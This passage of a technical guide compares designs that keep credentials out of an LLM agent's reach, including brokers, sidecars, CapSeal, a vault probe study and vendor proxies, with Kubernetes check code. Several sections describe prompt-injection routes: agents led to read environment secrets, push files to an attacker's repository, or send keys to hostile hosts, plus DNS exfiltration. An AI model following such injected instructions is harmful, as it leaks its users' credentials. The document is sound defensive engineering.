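All the agent's packages share one process, so a compromised library can search that process's memory for the billing key even if the import check passes. This is a practical risk. Jin and colleagues point to recent compromises of axios and LiteLLM, two widely used libraries.

The remedy is a broker. `gateway`, `connectors` and `vault` move to a separate process, and the agent's process keeps only a small client:

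```python
# app/client.py
import json, socket

class GatewayClient:
    def __init__(self, address):
        self._address = address

    def call(self, handle, action, args):
        with socket.create_connection(self._address, timeout=30) as link:
            with link.makefile("rw") as stream:
                stream.write(json.dumps([handle, action, args]) + "\n")
                stream.flush()
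                return json.loads(stream.readline())
```

`app` passes this object to `Agent` instead of the gateway, and a similar method forwards calls to the model. Code that follows `gateway.call.__globals__` now reaches only ordinary library modules. If the build also leaves the three packages out of the agent's image, `import vault` fails because the module isn't there.

Besides running as a separate process, the broker needs its own user account or, better, its own container, which has separate files and a separate view of running processes. On Linux, a program can normally read the environment variables of another program that runs under the same user account. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes this problem in GitHub Actions, the company's service for builds and other automated jobs. Tokens there are stored in environment variables and settings files that every process on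 the virtual machine can read, so an agent with a shell could find them after a prompt injection.

The broker also has to identify the user behind each request. If it relied on a username in each message, hostile code in the agent could impersonate the finance director. The accounts team can avoid this by starting one broker for each session, with that user's grants, and letting only that session's agent connect to it.

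### The sidecar in *Caging the Agents*

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a design for nine agents at a healthcare technology company. The design uses Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines and groups them into units called pods. A sidecar, which is a helper container in the same pod as the main one, holds all the agent's credentials.

To call the model, the agent sends a request without a key to `localhost:8443/v1/messages`, where the sidecar is listening. The sidecar limits the request rate, destination and message size. It then adds the API key, forwards the request to `api.anthropic.com` and returns the response. An attacker who takes over the agent's container can send requests through the sidecar but can't read the key.

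The abstract presents this as part of a 90-day deployment, but the paper later lists the sidecar as part of a target the company was still migrating to. The newest version of the agents' machines, dated 9 March 2026, kept credentials in `.env` files. The oldest is dated 3 February, so the dated versions cover only 34 days. Maiti reports no test in which anyone tried to get a key out of the sidecar.

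The measured results concern the older machines, where an audit on 11 March found 12 credentials in one machine's shell start-up file, an AWS key in another's, and, on two machines, settings files that every local user could read. The company fixed these faults the same day, but several other `.env` files remained an open problem. The findings are good evidence that the company needed something like the sidecar, but they don't show that the sidecar works. The auditor was itself an AI agent with remote access to all nine machines. If its model read those files in full, the credentials entered its context too.

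Sharing a pod also lets the agent's container reach every site the sidecar can, because Kubernetes applies network rules to whole pods. Maiti's list for research agents includes GitHub, so an injected instruction could supply the attacker's own GitHub token and have the agent upload files to the attacker's repository. If the broker has its own pod, the agent's network rules can allow connections only to the broker.

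### A request through CapSeal

CapSeal's broker runs on the same machine as the agent. They communicate through a Unix domain socket, a local connection for which the operating system can identify the process at the other end. A request to a model provider goes through six steps:

1. The agent registers. The broker gets the caller's identity from the operating system and opens a session.
2. The agent asks for permission to use a named key for one kind of request.
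3. The broker's policy grants this, refuses it or demands extra approval.
4. The agent receives a handle and uses it to submit the request, along with a sequence number, a random value and the time.
5. The broker rejects the request if the handle has expired, the message is a repeat or the agent has used up its quota. It checks the request against the agreed limits, adds the key and sends it.
6. The broker removes credentials from the reply, returns it, and records the call in a log designed to reveal tampering.

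A CapSeal handle works only in the session that received it, so another process can't use a copy found in a log. This makes it much closer to a true capability than `billing_readonly` is.

The broker logs in to remote machines over SSH and runs approved commands itself. A common alternative is to give the agent a socket that signs login requests, but an attacker could use that socket to log in elsewhere without seeing the key. The broker also compares the remote machine's identity key with an expected value. In the paper's example, that value is only `ssh-ed25519`, which names a type of key that many machines use, so a real deployment would need the full key.

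Jin and colleagues built a prototype of CapSeal in Rust and tested it with scripted requests. When the agent held an HTTP API key directly, the key leaked in every trial where it was requested. With CapSeal, it never leaked, though this nearly follows from the design, since the agent doesn't hold the key. The systems didn't differ on any other security measure. None leaked an SSH key or made an unauthorised request, so the tests don't show whether CapSeal's limits on hosts and commands prevent misuse. The upper confidence limit of 3.7% for unauthorised use implies about 100 trials for each system and protocol.

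The speed measurements are more informative. Across 500 trials for each protocol, the broker added a median of 0.149 milliseconds to an HTTP request and 0.208 milliseconds to an SSH command. The servers were local, and the SSH figure excludes login time.

Future work includes protected hardware for the broker, outside storage for proofs of the audit log, and full tests against remote SSH machines. The design assumes the attacker doesn't have administrator access to the machine, because an administrator can read the broker's memory.

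### Sixteen probes of a commercial vault

Kenney and colleagues tested their employer's product, Corvic Security Vault, on 27 September 2026. When code in the product's Python sandbox sends a request to an outside service, a component outside the sandbox adds the key. The researchers ran code inside the sandbox to look for the key.

Kenney and colleagues ran two experiments, one with a connector for FRED and one with a connector for GitHub. The method requires a positive control, in which an authenticated call to the connector's own service must succeed. In the negative controls, echo services, which return whatever headers they receive, must not return a key, and an unrelated service must reject the request as unauthenticated. They explain that without both kinds of control, a clean result could just mean that the sandbox had no network connection.

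The 16 probes fell into seven groups. Five probes tested whether the vault added the credential only for the approved host. Five other groups had two probes each: environment variables, mounted files, disclosure to other sites, visibility of the credential to the calling code, and cloud metadata services, where programs on a cloud machine can often fetch tokens. The remaining probe covered authorised use.

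All 16 probes gave the expected result. The sandbox had 20 environment variables, none with a suspicious name or a recognisable key, and none of 12 common credential files existed. A request prepared in the sandbox had no authorization header. Three echo services returned no credential, and OpenAI's API rejected the unauthenticated calls in both experiments. Requests to two metadata services timed out after six seconds. The GitHub call succeeded, although the calling code had supplied no key.

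The authenticated call to FRED failed because the vault put the key in a header instead of in the web address. The 16 results exclude this failure because the researchers scored whether a connector worked separately from whether it was secure. They describe the failed call as a functional failure with a secure outcome.

But it also means that the FRED experiment lacks the positive control its method requires. FRED's error message shows that the sandbox had a network connection, but FRED would have sent the same message if the vault had added no key. In that case, the echo services would have returned no key, whether or not the vault restricts keys to approved hosts.

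The GitHub experiment has a working positive control, but it repeated only the probes of the environment, the prepared request, two echo services and one unrelated API. Only the FRED experiment searched for credential files, so the study never searched the sandbox's files for a key that the vault had just been shown to use.

The search method adds to the doubt because it relied on the prefixes of common token formats and on suspicious variable names. A FRED key is 32 lower-case letters and digits with no prefix, so the search could have missed one in a variable with an ordinary name. Planting a credential beforehand would have solved this problem.

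Kenney and colleagues list several cases they didn't test. Three matter particularly for the accounts agent:

- **Redirects.** The approved service may send the request on to another server. If the component that adds keys follows the redirect itself, it could send the key there too.
- **Token refresh.** When a short-lived token expires, the vault has to request a new one. The reply contains a working credential, which must not reach the sandbox.
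- **A hostile destination.** An attacker who controls the approved service receives the key legitimately and can return it in the reply, where the agent can read it.

The researchers acknowledge that the study can't be used to estimate a leak rate, because they chose the 16 probes by hand. In their own risk scores, the danger of someone finding a credential in the running environment falls from 20 to 4, while the danger from a connector with too many permissions barely changes.

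The accounts team can improve on this method by combining it with planted credentials and fake services. Each probe runs inside the agent's container and has a control to show that it could have found a leak:

| Probe | Expected result | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Search all environment variables and readable files | No planted credential | The same search in the broker's container finds all five |
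| Request March's invoices | The invoices arrive without a key | The fake billing service records the planted key |
| Try to read the broker's environment through `/proc` | Access fails | The broker can read its own |
| Connect to an unapproved server | The connection fails | The same server accepts a connection from outside |
| Have the billing service redirect the request | The other server receives no key | The billing service did receive it |
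| Have the billing service return the key | The agent's copy of the result omits it | The broker's copy of the reply contains it |

### How Anthropic, GitHub and OpenAI separate credentials

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a change to a service that hosts agents for customers. In the original design, code that Claude generated ran in the same container as credentials. An attacker only had to use a prompt injection to get Claude to read its own environment, and could then use the credentials to start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic considered giving the credentials fewer permissions but didn't want to rely on assumptions about what an increasingly capable model could do with them. Instead, it moved the credentials out of reach of the generated code.

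For tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside services, the credentials are now stored in a separate vault. Claude calls a proxy, which receives a session token, uses it to fetch the right credential from the vault, and calls the service. The program that runs the model's loop never receives the credential either.

For Git, the service instead uses a repository's access token to clone the repository into the sandbox during initialization, then adds the token to the local Git configuration so that later commands work. Anthropic says the agent never handles the token, but doesn't explain what prevents generated code from reading that configuration. A team that copies this setup should search the configuration for a planted token.

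Anthropic also reports that the median wait for the model's first output fell by about 60% after the redesign. That gain came from starting containers only when a session needed one, so it isn't evidence that separating credentials makes an agent faster.

GitHub's hosted agents use a similar division. The agent runs in one container, a proxy in another holds the model provider's token, and a gateway in a third holds the credentials for MCP tools. Coding agents also need compilers and other programs from the host machine, so GitHub makes the host's files readable from the agent's container and hides selected folders behind empty ones. A secret in an unlisted folder stays visible, which is the weakness Saltzer and Schroeder described in lists of forbidden things.

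The proxy also doesn't check which program is calling it. GitHub's *Security Architecture* warns against treating the proxy as a barrier to other code in the agent's container. Such code can't read the model provider's token through the proxy, but may be able to use the token.

Many command-line tools expect a key in an environment variable. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) describes OpenAI's hosted containers, which have only a placeholder for the key. A proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key when a request leaves for an approved destination. Such a proxy has to decrypt an encrypted request before changing it, so the container must trust the proxy's certificate.

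Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes the same method, with a list of permitted domains for each key. The list is essential because under the "unrestricted" setting in Anthropic's API, the service inserts the key into requests to any host that the sandbox may contact. If an attacker controls one of those hosts, an injected instruction can leak the key just by getting the agent to send the placeholder there.

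A sandbox usually has to hold some credential to identify itself. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* says that generated code can read this key, so OpenAI limits it to connecting environments and advises developers to keep their main API key elsewhere. None of these accounts reports how often attacks succeeded before or after the change.

### Checks on the container configuration

The import check matters less once the agent's image doesn't contain the secret store, but a mistake in the container configuration can still expose a credential to the agent. A build-time guard can check that configuration just as it checks source code.

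*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes a reference architecture for agents on Kubernetes. Tool servers hold the credentials, and the agent reaches those servers through a gateway. The settings turn off the access token that Kubernetes puts in each pod by default, identify each sandbox image by a hash of its contents, and limit the agent's connections to named hosts. The paper reports no measurements, but a build can check each of these settings.

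This function checks the accounts agent's pod, assuming that the broker has a pod of its own:

```python
import yaml

ALLOWED_ENV = {"BROKER_ADDRESS", "LOG_LEVEL"}

def problems(path):
    with open(path) as file:
        pod = yaml.safe_load(file)["spec"]["template"]["spec"]
    found = []
    if pod.get("automountServiceAccountToken") is not False:
        found.append("Kubernetes access token")
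    if pod.get("hostPID"):
        found.append("view of the host's processes")
    for volume in pod.get("volumes", []):
        if set(volume) != {"name", "emptyDir"}:
            found.append(f"volume {volume['name']}")
    for box in pod["containers"] + pod.get("initContainers", []):
        if "@sha256:" not in box["image"]:
            found.append(f"image without a hash in {box['name']}")
        if box.get("envFrom"):
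            found.append(f"bulk import of variables in {box['name']}")
        for var in box.get("env", []):
            if var["name"] not in ALLOWED_ENV or "valueFrom" in var:
                found.append(f"variable {var['name']}")
    return found
```

The build fails if the function returns anything. The function lists what the pod may have, so it rejects any other volume that contains secrets, even a kind the team has never used. It doesn't check the values of permitted variables, so someone could still paste a key into `LOG_LEVEL`. It would also miss a set-up script that downloads a token and writes it to an empty folder. A secret scanner might catch the pasted key, and the file search in the table of probes would catch a planted token in the folder.

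The image needs a separate check because it may contain a credential that isn't in the configuration. The build can use planted credentials wherever it normally needs real ones, then search for them with `forms` everywhere a secret scanner has to read.

The last check covers the destinations each process may connect to. The agent's list should contain only the broker, because the broker also makes the calls to the model. The broker's list should match each handle to the host its key belongs to, such as `api.stlouisfed.org` for the FRED key. GitHub's compiler for agent workflows similarly rejects secrets in a workflow's expressions, and its strict mode requires an explicit list of destinations without wildcards.

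Restricting connections to a list of hosts can leave gaps. Podala Narasimha's example still lets the agent look up any domain name, so hostile code could send data out by encoding it in the names it looks up.

These checks examine the configuration in the repository, which may differ from what is running. An administrator can edit a live deployment, and some Kubernetes tools add containers or variables when a pod starts. The team should therefore also run the probes on a deployed test copy and repeat them after changes to the cluster.

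### Choosing between one process and two

| Event | One process with an import boundary | Broker in its own pod |
|---|---|---|
| A developer imports `vault` in prompt code | The build fails | The build fails, and the module is missing from the image |
| A connector logs its key | The key reaches the program's log | The key reaches the broker's log |
| A library in the agent turns hostile | It can steal every key | It can make only the calls that the broker permits |
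| A library in the broker turns hostile | Not applicable | It can steal every key |
| The model follows an injected instruction | It can misuse permitted actions | It can misuse permitted actions |

The main gain is in the third row. The fourth row is a reason to keep the broker small and use as few libraries as possible. If the broker's log goes to the same service as the agent's, a key in that log is no safer than before.

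Speed is rarely a reason to avoid a broker. Maiti puts a model's response time at 500 to 3,000 milliseconds, and CapSeal added less than a quarter of a millisecond to each call, though a broker on another machine would add more. A bigger drawback is the extra work of building and updating two images, delivering credentials to the broker, and tracing a failed call through two logs. Every tool also stops working if the broker stops.

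The simpler design is adequate when mistakes are the main concern. The accounts agent qualifies if it has a fixed set of tools, runs no code the model writes, uses a few well-maintained libraries, and holds keys that can only read data the team could tolerate losing. Anthropic likewise presents a proxy outside the agent's environment as an option for deployments that need more protection than Claude Code's defaults.

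An agent needs a broker if it has a shell, runs generated programs or installs other people's skills, because any of these can put hostile code next to the keys. A key that can move money may justify a broker even in an agent with none of these, since one tampered library could steal it. The team can start by moving only that key and its connector into the broker.

A team that starts with one process can move the secret store to a second one later without rewriting the agent. The code in `agent` uses only the gateway's `call` and `ask_model` methods, so `app` can pass it the client in place of the gateway. The import boundary keeps this change small by preventing other code from depending on `vault` in the meantime.
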